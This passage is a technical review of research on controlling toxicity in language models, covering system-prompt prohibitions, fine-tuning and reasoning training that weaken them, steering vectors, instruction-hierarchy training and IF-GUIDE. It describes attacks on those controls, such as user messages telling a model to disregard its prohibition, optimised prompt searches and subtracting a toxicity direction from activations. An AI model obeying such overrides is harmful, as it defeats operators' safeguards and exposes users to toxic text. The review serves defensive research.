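More toxic openings didn't always produce more toxic responses. GPT-4 wrote a new set of openings with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for the original toxic set. Under the neutral system prompt, GPT-4's toxicity probability fell from 31% to 19% on the new set, and GPT-3.5's fell from 32% to 13%, probably because the models refused more often when the toxicity was blatant. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) also found that the link between a prompt's toxicity and the response's varied by task. Creative writing was the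 riskiest task, with toxic responses up to twice as likely as in other tasks.

These results are dated because newer models have replaced all the ones tested. Kini and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using *DecodingTrust*'s 1,200 toxic openings. They wrote three neutral system prompts and six that requested toxicity in various ways, and they added five that forbade it. Most of those five stressed that the rule held even if the user asked for toxic text. The user's message asked the model to continue the opening in about 150 words, and Perspective API scored the result.

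For the five instructed models, a system prompt requesting toxicity raised the average toxicity score from 17.72% to 34.20%, while one forbidding it lowered the score only to 13.46%. The average understates the benefit of forbidding toxicity because Perspective scores even harmless text above zero. With the forbidding prompt, the share of responses that scored at least 0.5, averaged over the same models, fell from 13.4% to 8.1%, a drop of about 40%.

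The five models also responded very differently. When toxicity was forbidden, Qwen3 4B's share of toxic responses fell from 7.0% to 1.0%, but Qwen2.5 1.5B's fell only from 7.3% to 6.6%. System prompts that requested toxicity raised the share from 21% to 67% for Qwen2.5 14B, but only from 3.2% to 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's result shows that an instructed model can resist such prompts, unlike GPT-4 in 2023, but the figures don't distinguish civil continuations from refusals.

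### Harmless training that weakens the control

Developers often take an instruction-tuned model and train it further for their own purposes. Hawkins and colleagues tested how this affects toxicity by training six instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with responses. Dolly covers tasks such as answering questions and summarising, and its makers didn't intend it to contain anything toxic. The researchers made a single pass through the data using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives the share of toxic continuations across all 2,400 prompts. Microsoft hasn't released the base versions of its Phi models.

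| | Base | Instructed | After training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Every model except Llama 2 became clearly more toxic. The two Gemma models, which had been the least toxic, lost the most control. Llama 2 started with the highest toxicity rate of the six, so it had less control to lose.

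Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations and leave the choice between them to future work. The first is that the new training makes the model forget the developer's safety training and drift back towards its base version. The second is that the model learns new habits from Dolly itself, in which case different models should end up with similar rates.

Their figures fit the second explanation somewhat better. Gemma 2B's rate ended up well above that of its base version, which forgetting alone wouldn't cause. Among the four models with known base rates, Llama 2 had the highest rate as a base model and the lowest after Dolly, and the reverse was true of Gemma 2B. If the models had been returning to their base versions, the order should have stayed roughly the same. All six models also finished within a fairly narrow range, from 5.8% to 8.8%. Still, four models is a small sample,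 and both processes could have contributed.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular variants of the same instruction-tuned models that other people had trained and shared online. A variant's purpose was a poor guide to its results. An "uncensored" Llama 2 wrote toxic text 10.0% of the time, but a Gemma 2 variant whose maker had tried to remove its refusals did so only 0.8% of the time, close to the original's 0.6%. This suggests that the original's low rate didn't depend mainly on refusing. A Phi-3 variant rose from 3.5% to 10.0%. A customer support version of Gemma 2B more than doubled its rate, though only from 1.1% to 2.4%.

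After the severe openings, the original Llama 3.1 8B wrote toxic text 7.2% of the time. A variant tuned for better Chinese did so 10.2% of the time, and one tuned for better German 5.7%. None of the variants came with published safety results, so anyone who downloaded one would have had to run such a test to learn whether its toxicity had changed.

### What happens when models learn to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with mathematics and programming. Kini and colleagues wanted to know whether turning an instructed model into a reasoning model preserves its behaviour on toxic openings. They grouped the reasoning models by three kinds of training:

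- **Supervised training** on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions with the steps written out.
- **Reinforcement learning**, which rewards the model for correct answers and similar results.
- **Distillation**, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

They scored only the final responses, not the reasoning that came before them.

The supervised group's average toxicity score was 41.93% under neutral system prompts and 40.89% under prompts that forbade toxicity, so the prohibition had almost no effect. The reinforcement learning group averaged 31.37% and 20.89%, and the distilled group 20.28% and 13.77%. Kini and colleagues compared these scores with the averages for all five instructed models, 17.72% and 13.46%, and concluded that supervised training raises toxicity the most, reinforcement learning raises it moderately, and distillation keeps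 it close to the original level.

However, the groups contain different models, and some of the instructed models were far more toxic than others to begin with. The next table compares each group with its baselines, the instructed models that Kini and colleagues paired with that group. It uses the paper's results for individual models and gives average toxicity scores in per cent, with the baselines before the arrow.

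| | Neutral system prompt | Toxicity requested | Toxicity forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 24.0 → 41.9 | 47.5 → 49.2 | 18.7 → 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.7 → 31.4 | 22.7 → 44.9 | 6.8 → 20.9 |
| Distillation | 20.0 → 20.3 | 37.7 → 45.1 | 15.6 → 13.8 |

In this comparison, toxicity under neutral prompts rose by 22 points in the reinforcement learning group and 18 points in the supervised group. The supervised group did worse only when the system prompt forbade toxicity.

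Even these pairings are unreliable, because many of the baselines aren't the models that the developers started from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that the four distilled models in this test began as base models or models specialised in mathematics. They never had the instruction tuning that they are supposed to have lost.

The reinforcement learning group has a similar problem. According to its model card, Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview* started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the average score under neutral prompts, which was 23.3% for the distilled model and 23.6% for DeepScaleR. Kini and colleagues also tested Agentica's *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview*, which was trained with reinforcement learning on programming instead of mathematics. They took its similar score of 23.9% as a sign that reinforcement learning itself causes the increase. But DeepCoder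 started from the same distilled model, so both models probably inherited their toxicity from it.

The other two models in the group are versions of Qwen3 4B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the original Qwen3 4B was trained by distillation from larger models, so it isn't a clear case of reinforcement learning either. These results don't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning on toxicity, but they provide very little evidence for one.

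The supervised models are a better test. According to its model card, simplescaling's *s1.1-1.5B* is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B with further training on reasoning traces. After that training, the system prompt had little effect on toxicity. The model's average toxicity score was 40.4% with a neutral system prompt, 43.3% with toxicity requested and 41.3% with toxicity forbidden. The instruction-tuned version had scored 11.9%, 27.5% and 10.5% under the same prompts.

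The gap between a model's toxicity scores when toxicity is requested and when it is forbidden roughly measures how much the system prompt controls the response. The gap shrank from 17 points to 2 for the 1.5B model, from 30 to 7 for the 7B model and from 40 to 16 for the 14B model. A small gap isn't always a fault, and instructed Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of only 2 points because its toxicity was low whatever the system prompt. The supervised models had small gaps mainly because their toxicity was high even when it was forbidden.

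Poor training may explain part of this result. The makers of *s1.1-1.5B* label it "Not evaluated" and recommend a much larger version. It scored 42.4% on a standard mathematics test, down from 49.8% for the model it was trained from, and solved no problems on a harder one. Training that harmed its mathematics could easily have weakened its ability to follow a system prompt too. The model might also have repeated parts of the toxic opening, which would raise its toxicity score under every system prompt. But the problem isn't confined to the smallest model. The 14B version stayed more sensitive to the system prompt, yet its toxicity score still rose from 27.4% to 44.3% under neutral prompts.

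There were also large differences among the distilled models, although the group's average toxicity barely changed under neutral prompts because two large changes mostly cancelled out. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B had about half the toxicity of its instructed baseline (15.7% against 32.6%), while the distilled Llama 8B had more than twice that of its baseline (19.7% against 8.1%). When the system prompt requested toxicity, the distilled Llama scored 50.1% and Meta's instructed version 8.1%. Both started from the same base model, so the gap reflects the difference between Meta's training and DeepSeek's.

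### Whether drift explains the change

Kini and colleagues' explanation for the increase is drift. Training for reasoning moves a model's whole pattern of responses away from the instructed version, they argue, and nothing in the training protects the behaviour that matters for safety. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the reasoning model, Q the instructed model, x a prompt and y a response, then

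D(P ‖ Q) = average of log [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] over responses y written by P

The divergence is large if the reasoning model often writes things that the instructed model would almost never write.

They measured it only for the 1.5B models. The first three rows of the table compare each reasoning model with instructed Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the last row compares the instructed model with its base version. All the figures are for toxic openings with a neutral system prompt.

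| | Divergence | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 474 | 40.4% |
| Distillation | 357 | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 346 | 23.6% |
| Instruction tuning | 23 | 11.9% |

The model that drifted furthest was also the most toxic, as the explanation predicts. But the reinforcement learning model is the distilled model with some extra training, and the two are almost the same in both columns. That leaves only two independent cases of training for reasoning. Even if divergence and toxicity were unrelated, the case with higher divergence would have an even chance of also having higher toxicity.

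The measure also grows with length, because the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with a term for every word. If two models differ by an average of 0.3 per word, a 50-word answer gives a divergence of 15, and 1,500 words of reasoning and answer give 450. Kini and colleagues make a related point by splitting the divergence into two parts. With z for the reasoning and y for the final answer,

divergence of z and y together = divergence of z + average divergence of y given z

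The first part can be very large even if the second is zero. They see this as a way for reasoning to cause broad drift. A model's divergence can also be huge simply because it writes long reasoning and the instructed model doesn't, regardless of how the toxicity of its answers changes.

A large divergence is a reason to test a model again, but it doesn't show whether the model has become more or less toxic. Instruction tuning moves a model away from its base version and usually makes it less toxic. The distilled Qwen 7B was less toxic than the instructed model it was paired with, even though it was trained differently.

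Kini and colleagues call this analysis "diagnostic rather than causal". To test the causal claim, researchers could train several copies of one instruction-tuned model on the same reasoning traces, each with a stronger penalty than the last for moving away from the original model's responses to toxic openings. If drift on those openings causes the toxicity, the copies with stronger penalties should be less toxic. Training more copies with the penalty applied to unrelated prompts instead would show whether drift in general matters or only drift on toxic openings.

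### Other languages, commercial models and sentiment

The toxic openings in these experiments were in English, including those Hawkins and colleagues gave to the Chinese and German variants. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a model resists a toxic opening in another language, in which it may have had less safety training.

There is also little evidence on current commercial models. The only commercial models in these comparisons are older ones from OpenAI, and developers don't always publish toxicity results. Kini and colleagues reviewed developers' evaluations and found that the reports for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 covered safety and bias but not toxicity. Small open models probably resist toxic openings less well than the best commercial models, but none of these comparisons measures the difference.

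There seems to be no comparable test of base and instruction-tuned models for sentiment. The closest is Liu and colleagues' test of DExperts on strongly negative prompts, but it applied decoding-time control to GPT-2, so it can't show what instruction tuning adds.

The toxicity results may not be a good guide to sentiment either. Developers train models to avoid toxic text whether or not anyone asks, but they have no reason to train them to avoid gloomy text. An instructed model given only a gloomy opening will probably continue it gloomily. If the user asks for a positive continuation, the model may comply by ignoring what the opening means, as Mistral did with the opening about ignorance in Ashok and Póczos's test. A sentiment classifier would count that as a success, so a sentiment test that uses such openings would also need to check whether each continuation makes sense.

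## Instructions that contradict the control and prompts found by search

Suppose a council uses a system prompt to instruct its parking chatbot to stay polite, and a user tells the chatbot to ignore that and be rude. An instruction-tuned model has to decide which instruction to follow. A method like InstructCTG does not train it to do this, because the instructions in the method's training examples never conflict.

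### What happens to a written prohibition

Wu and colleagues tested such conflicts on instruction-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9, 12 and 27 billion parameters. A system prompt forbade some feature of the text, and the user's message asked for that feature and told the model to disregard the prohibition. The 20 features included emojis, exclamation marks, all capital letters, the past tense and replies in Spanish. These are matters of format and style that a program can check, so the results apply only indirectly to toxicity or sentiment.

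Each output received three marks from 0 to 2: one for leaving out the feature (a), one for answering the user's question (b) and one for fluency (c). The suppression score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

With this formula, a single low mark greatly reduces the overall score. Marks of 0.2, 2 and 2 have an ordinary average of 1.4 but a harmonic mean of 0.5, so a fluent, helpful answer full of forbidden emojis still scores badly.

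The table gives the scores for the two largest models. "Requested" means the user asked for the forbidden feature, and "contradicted" means the user also told the model to ignore the prohibition. The last row is for a steering vector, which suppresses the feature without a written prohibition.

| | 12B, requested | 12B, contradicted | 27B, requested | 27B, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition before the user's message | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
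| Prohibition after the user's message | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Steering vector | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

When the prohibition came first, the contrary instruction lowered the score by 44% for the 12B model and 64% for the 27B model. Wu and colleagues found the same tendency across all four sizes, which they attribute to better models following instructions more readily, including instructions to ignore the system prompt. *DecodingTrust* offered a similar explanation for why GPT-4 followed system prompts that told it to be toxic.

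Other tests don't show larger models doing worse in general. *Control Illusion* (2025) put conflicting constraints in the system prompt and the user's message. Llama 70B obeyed the higher-priority constraint 16.4% of the time and Llama 8B 10.1%, but GPT-4o obeyed it slightly less often (40.8%) than the smaller GPT-4o mini (45.8%). *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on conflicts of this kind, and scores rose with size, from 32% for the 4B model to 35% for the 8B and 41% for the 14B.

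The way Gemma receives its instructions may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues placed the prohibition directly before or after the user's text. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 2, the family that includes the 2B and 9B models, doesn't support a system prompt. When one message contains two contradictory sentences, there is little reason to give the first more authority. If the second says to disregard the first, obeying it is a reasonable reading of the whole message.

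### How a steering vector adds or removes a concept

A steering vector doesn't depend on how the model interprets the prompt, because it changes the activations directly. An activation is a long list of numbers, and each layer has one for each token.

Wu and colleagues find the direction by training. For each concept, they collect 72 pairs of responses written by GPT-4o mini. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one includes the concept. In one pair for the concept of biochemistry, the instruction is to explain what a fixed asset is. The plain response defines the term, and the other compares a fixed asset to a protein that keeps an organisation's metabolism running. Training adjusts only the vector for the direction, not the language model.

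If h is the activation, w the steering vector and α the strength, the vector strengthens a concept by addition:

h ← h + αw

(Wu and colleagues' version also adds a learned constant.) To remove the concept, the method subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h ← h − [max(0, h · w) / ‖w‖²] w

Here h · w is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of h and w and adding the results, and ‖w‖² is the dot product of w with itself. Because of the maximum, the formula leaves the activation unchanged when it already points away from the concept.

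This example uses two dimensions, although real activations have thousands. Let w = (1, 1), so ‖w‖² = 2, and let h = (3, 1). Then h · w = 3 + 1 = 4, and the component of h along w is (4/2) × (1, 1) = (2, 2). Subtracting this component from h leaves (1, −1), whose dot product with w is zero. Adding αw to h instead, with α = 2, gives (5, 3), whose dot product with w is 8, so the concept is twice as strong as in h.

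A developer can also suppress a concept by adding the vector with a negative α. The next table compares the two kinds of suppression on this activation and on one that doesn't contain the concept.

| Activation | Strengthened (α = 2) | Component removed | Negative steering (α = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), concept present | (5, 3) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1), concept absent | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −3) |

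Removal subtracts exactly the amount of the concept detected in each activation. Negative steering shifts every activation by the same amount, even when the concept is absent, so it can disturb unrelated text. Wu and colleagues use removal while training the vector but negative steering in their suppression tests.

Training combines two preferences. With the vector added, the model should prefer the response that has the concept, and with the component removed, it should prefer the response that doesn't. Let L(r) be the average log probability per token of response r, and let "with" and "without" stand for the two responses in a pair. Then

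A = β₁ × L(with) − L(without), calculated with the vector added

B = β₂ × L(without) − L(with), calculated with the component removed

loss = −log σ(A) − log σ(B)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, so the loss falls as A and B rise. The weights β₁ and β₂ are at least 1, and they grow when the unsteered model gives the preferred response a much lower probability than the other one. The larger weights matter because a good language model gives a very low probability to a biochemical account of fixed assets. An earlier method penalised differences between the steered model and the original, and it scored far lower.

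### Where steering beats a prompt and where it loses

Steering held up better than the prohibition under contrary instructions, but its score still fell by 21% on the 12B model and 24% on the 27B model. The choice of layer also made a large difference. On the 9B model, a vector applied at layer 20 scored 0.95 under contrary instructions, while one applied at layer 31 scored 0.52.

The "requested" columns show that steering already led on these 20 features without instructions contradicting the prohibition. Its scores there are somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues used the same test to choose the vector's strength. The written prohibition did better on a broader set of concepts, mostly subjects such as online gambling. When users' messages drew the concept out, the prohibition scored 1.30 on the 12B model and 1.26 on the 27B model, while the vector scored about 1.03 on both. Steering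 may therefore have led in the test with contrary instructions because of those instructions or because the concepts were different. The large falls in the prohibition's score on the same 20 features are better evidence that contrary instructions weaken it.

Prompting also beat steering at putting a concept into ordinary answers, except in one of the two tests on the 2B model. Prompting scored 1.49 overall on the 12B model and 1.55 on the 27B model, while the vector scored 1.23 and 1.27. An operator whose users rarely contradict the system prompt would lose quality by switching to a vector.

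On the 12B model, the vector was effective against emojis, exclamation marks and replies in a particular language, but less so against the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks. Wu and colleagues suggest that a feature the model seldom uses unless asked gives a clearer training signal, because the two responses in each pair differ more. Instruction-tuned models rarely produce toxic text, so by this reasoning toxicity should be one of the easier attributes to suppress, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

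In one of their samples, the user wrote entirely in capitals and asked for instructions on wrapping a present, also in capitals. The steered model introduced a guide "using all capital letters" and then wrote it in normal type. The instruction apparently still influenced the response, but the vector prevented the capitals from appearing.

Moving the system prompt to the end of the input is a simpler remedy, with mixed results. It helped a little when users only requested the feature, but when users gave contrary instructions, it did much worse than putting the prohibition first. In another test, Wu and colleagues filled very long prompts with examples of the forbidden behaviour. On the 12B model, putting the prohibition at the end worked about as well as steering, and both did much better than putting it at the beginning. However, when the system prompt comes last, the model often repeats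 parts of it in its answer, which is a problem if the operator wants to keep the prompt private.

### The cost of a stronger vector

An operator who relies on a steering vector has to leave it on for every user, including those who ask for help with arithmetic. Bao and colleagues measured the drawbacks of doing this. They reversed Wu and colleagues' test, so that the steering added a concept and the user asked the model to leave it out.

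Bao and colleagues compared two kinds of vector. A full-sequence vector changes the activation of every token in the prompt and the answer. A prompt-only vector changes the activations of only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. It affects the answer indirectly, because the model attends to those tokens as it generates the answer. For both kinds, they train the strength α together with the direction, so they don't have to search for a good α for each concept.

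The table shows results for Qwen2.5 32B. The first two columns give overall scores from 0 to 2, which combine the presence of the concept with relevance and fluency. The other columns give accuracy in per cent on short versions of two standard tests.

| | Ordinary requests | User asks to omit the concept | Arithmetic | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 97.0 | 74.0 |
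| Written prompt | 1.06 | 0.13 | 93.4 | 63.8 |
| Full-sequence vector | 0.98 | 0.93 | 6.9 | 39.2 |
| Full-sequence, 80% strength | – | 0.72 | 25.9 | 49.0 |
| Full-sequence, 50% strength | – | 0.14 | 77.6 | 62.1 |
| Prompt-only vector | 1.10 | 0.78 | 79.2 | 59.2 |

The user's contrary request barely weakened the effect of the full-sequence vector, but with that vector the model could hardly do arithmetic. Halving the vector's strength restored most of the model's arithmetic accuracy but removed almost all of its resistance to the request. With the prompt-only vector, the model was about as accurate at arithmetic as with the half-strength vector, and its score under the contrary request was much higher. Results on the two Gemma 2 models were similar.

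Bao and colleagues looked for the cause in one example on the 2B model. With the full-sequence vector, several parts of the network almost stopped attending to the instruction and attended mainly to the token that marks the start of the text. With the prompt-only vector, attention stayed closer to normal. This fits the arithmetic results, since a model that barely attends to a problem can't solve it, but one example is weak evidence for a general explanation.

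The arithmetic scores slightly overstate the loss, because Bao and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless the number itself appeared. Some of the concepts concerned programming, and a steered model sometimes answered with a program that would have produced the right number. A vector against toxicity might also do less harm to arithmetic, since keeping answers civil is a milder intervention than making a model mention a subject unrelated to the question.

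On the arithmetic prompts, which were about a thousand tokens long, the prompt-only vector expressed its concept less well than the full-sequence vector on both Gemma models. It did better than the full-sequence vector on Qwen2.5 32B, so having only a few altered tokens in a long text may be less of a problem for larger models.

The written prompt's score fell from 1.06 to 0.13, but Bao and colleagues seem to have put the steering prompt and the objection in the same user message. A person who asks for a concept and then asks for an answer without it has changed their mind, so the model is right to follow the later request. The score therefore measures how easily later text can override a prompt, not whether the model respects an operator's authority.

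### Training models to rank instructions

To follow that authority, a model must identify who wrote each instruction and whose instructions take priority. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. In the usual version, the system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, which take priority over text from tools such as a search engine.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy by narrowing a set of acceptable responses. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, starting with the highest. Then

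Bᵢ = the responses in both Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ, if there are any

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if there are none

If the council requires politeness and the user asks for a reply in Spanish, the model should write a polite reply in Spanish. If the user asks for a rude reply in Spanish, no reply can satisfy both the council and the user. Under a literal reading of the formula, the model would then ignore the whole request, including the Spanish. Zheng and colleagues state the rule more usefully when they say the model should reject only the conflicting part of the request and help with the rest.

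Many models don't follow such a ranking without special training. In *Control Illusion*, most models obeyed the higher-priority constraint in only 9.6% to 45.8% of conflicts, although they followed single constraints much more reliably. Explaining the ranking to the model may not help. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark for instruction hierarchies, tested adding a paragraph that spelled out the order of priority and found no noticeable improvement.

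Zheng and colleagues train models to reason about conflicts between the system prompt and the user's message before they answer. They took about 7,200 examples in which the system prompt sets a rule for format, length or keywords, and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite half of the user messages so that they conflicted with the rule. In one example, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted passages, and the user asks for a meal plan with no special formatting. A program checks whether the answer obeys the system prompt, and reinforcement learning rewards the model if it does.

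The table shows their percentage scores on the conflicting part of *IHEval*. All the models reason before answering. The hint is a short instruction to think about how the two prompts relate and to give the system prompt priority.

| | No hint | Hint | Hint and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
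| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |

Training raised the scores of the four weaker models by 17 to 23 points, but they still scored much lower when instructions conflicted. The trained Qwen3 14B scored 91% on the part of the benchmark without conflicts. For Qwen3.6 35B, the hint alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement, whereas *IHEval* found that an explanation doesn't help. Newer reasoning models may be able to apply a stated priority rule that older models could not.

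Guo and colleagues come closest to training on attributes. Some of their system prompts require a certain sentiment or forbid swearing, while others ban emojis or tell the model to protect a password. During training, a second language model writes the user's message and revises it until it finds one likely to make the current model break the rule. The model being trained therefore faces new adversarial messages as it improves, which is a harder test than a fixed set of conflicting instructions.

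They applied this to GPT-5 Mini. Its average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On a separate set of conflicts between system and user instructions, its score rose from 84% to 95%. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of whether users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

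These results pool sentiment and swearing with many tasks unrelated to tone, so the gain on those two attributes could be larger or smaller than the average. Guo and colleagues used short Python programs to compute the rewards because they wanted to avoid judges that a model could learn to fool. A short program can detect a swear word, but it would probably miss a contemptuous reply without one. The word list behind InstructCTG's toxicity labels has the same weakness.

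Another approach is to train on conflicts that rarely occur in practice. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals, which are tasks such as "summarise this paper", from constraints on how to do them, such as "in three bullet points". They found no conflicts between goals in two existing training sets, so they wrote 9,544. In a typical example, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message tells the model to swap the capital and small letters in the system prompt. The right answer is the user's message, unaltered, inside the tags. Training on such examples teaches the model to treat lower-priority text as material to work on, even when it is phrased as a command.

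They measure success by

conflict resistance = performance with a conflict / performance without one

If a model completes a task 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time when a user interferes, its conflict resistance is 75%. The training raised average resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, on benchmarks quite unlike the training data. Adding the examples to part of an existing training set raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with using that data alone. In a few cases resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as a sign of overcorrection. They didn't search for prompts that defeat the trained models.

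A user's demand for rudeness and an operator's demand for politeness are both constraints, so this training contains no similar examples. The wide transfer gives some reason to expect better control of attributes too, but the benchmarks cover rule following, competing tasks, security and tool use, and don't score tone or toxicity separately.

This kind of training also makes models better at refusing dangerous requests. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the rate of unsafe behaviour in Guo and colleagues' model fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Zheng and colleagues' training improved Qwen3 8B's score on a set of harmful requests by 22.8 points, although the training examples had nothing to do with safety. Their system prompt for that test also forbade offensive language, but the test was about harmful requests, so the result doesn't show whether the tone improved. A model can refuse a dangerous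 request with one decision at the start of its answer, but it has to stay polite in every sentence, so it might become much better at refusing without getting any better at resisting prompts that push it to be rude.

### Removing the source of toxicity from training

A model that ranks instructions correctly may still be vulnerable to an optimised prompt, because such a prompt need not contain an instruction. *IF-GUIDE* tries to make toxic output harder to elicit by changing what the model learns from its training text.

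The method first has to find the text responsible. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. The calculation uses gradients, which give the direction in which the parameters would move to make a piece of text more likely. For each token w in the training data,

score(w) = (g_toxic − g_safe) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of log P(w | earlier text))

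Here g_toxic is the average gradient for a set of toxic continuations, and g_safe is the average for harmless ones. The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ corrects for this. A token gets a high score if learning to predict it would also push the model towards toxic writing. Subtracting g_safe prevents high scores for words like "the", which help a model write any kind of text.

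The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Mark the 1% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Rank documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score.
3. Work down the ranking, selecting each marked token and its immediate neighbours, until the selection reaches 2% of the training data.
4. Train the model to predict everything else and to avoid predicting the selected tokens.

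The loss for the last step is

loss = −Σ log P(w), over ordinary tokens, + λ × Σ log P(w), over selected tokens

With λ = 1, a selected token has the same weight in the loss as an ordinary one but the opposite sign. This penalty is harsher than the unlikelihood objective that Korbak and colleagues found most robust against searches for toxicity. If the model lowers the probability of a selected token from 0.05 to 0.001, the unlikelihood loss falls by only about 0.05, so training soon does little more to suppress that token. The *IF-GUIDE* loss falls by 3.9 and keeps falling as the probability approaches zero.

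Deleting influential text worked badly. Removing up to 10% of the training examples with the highest ordinary influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the data reduced it by a third and raised perplexity by 21%.

The full method worked much better on ordinary tests. For Pythia 410M, a small base model, the share of toxic openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 82% to 13%. Filtering out toxic documents reduced it to 47%, and direct preference optimisation to 63%. Perplexity rose only from 20.8 to 21.9 for Pythia, but from 17.8 to 23.0 for a Llama model with one billion parameters. Applying the method to an already trained model, with some further training, avoided nearly all this loss of fluency.

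The test with optimised prompts also used Pythia 410M. It took 100 openings that had highly toxic endings in the original data and ran an automated search for text to add to each one that would make the model produce the toxic ending. The optimised prompts raised the share of openings for which the model's most probable continuation was toxic to between 0.39 and 0.43 for the base model and the preference-trained one, and to 0.22 for the *IF-GUIDE* model. With 100 openings, a gap of at least 17 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

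The method's advantage was smaller here than on ordinary toxic openings, where it cut the toxic share to about a sixth of the base model's. The two measures differ, since one uses the worst of 25 continuations and the other uses a single one, but searching for prompts does seem to recover part of what the training suppressed. The model is also much smaller than a commercial chatbot and has no instruction tuning. The result is a reason to try the method on larger models, but it doesn't show how well they would resist such prompts.

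Preference training gave little or no protection against the search, perhaps because the search had to undo only a small correction in the model's last layers. The paper tested a one-billion-parameter Pythia on prompts after which the base model predicted a toxic word, and tracked that word's probability from layer to layer. The preference-trained model behaved like the base model until the last three layers, where the average probability fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. In the *IF-GUIDE* model, the average never rose above 0.004.

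One of the paper's experiments suggests that its models represent toxicity internally, although the paper concludes that they don't. The experiment estimated each model's "toxicity direction" as the average activation on toxic prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations made the base model more toxic and had no effect on the *IF-GUIDE* model, but subtracting it made the *IF-GUIDE* model produce toxic text for every tested prompt. The model had apparently learned to use the direction to suppress toxic text, and someone with access to its activations could still make it write such text by subtracting the direction.
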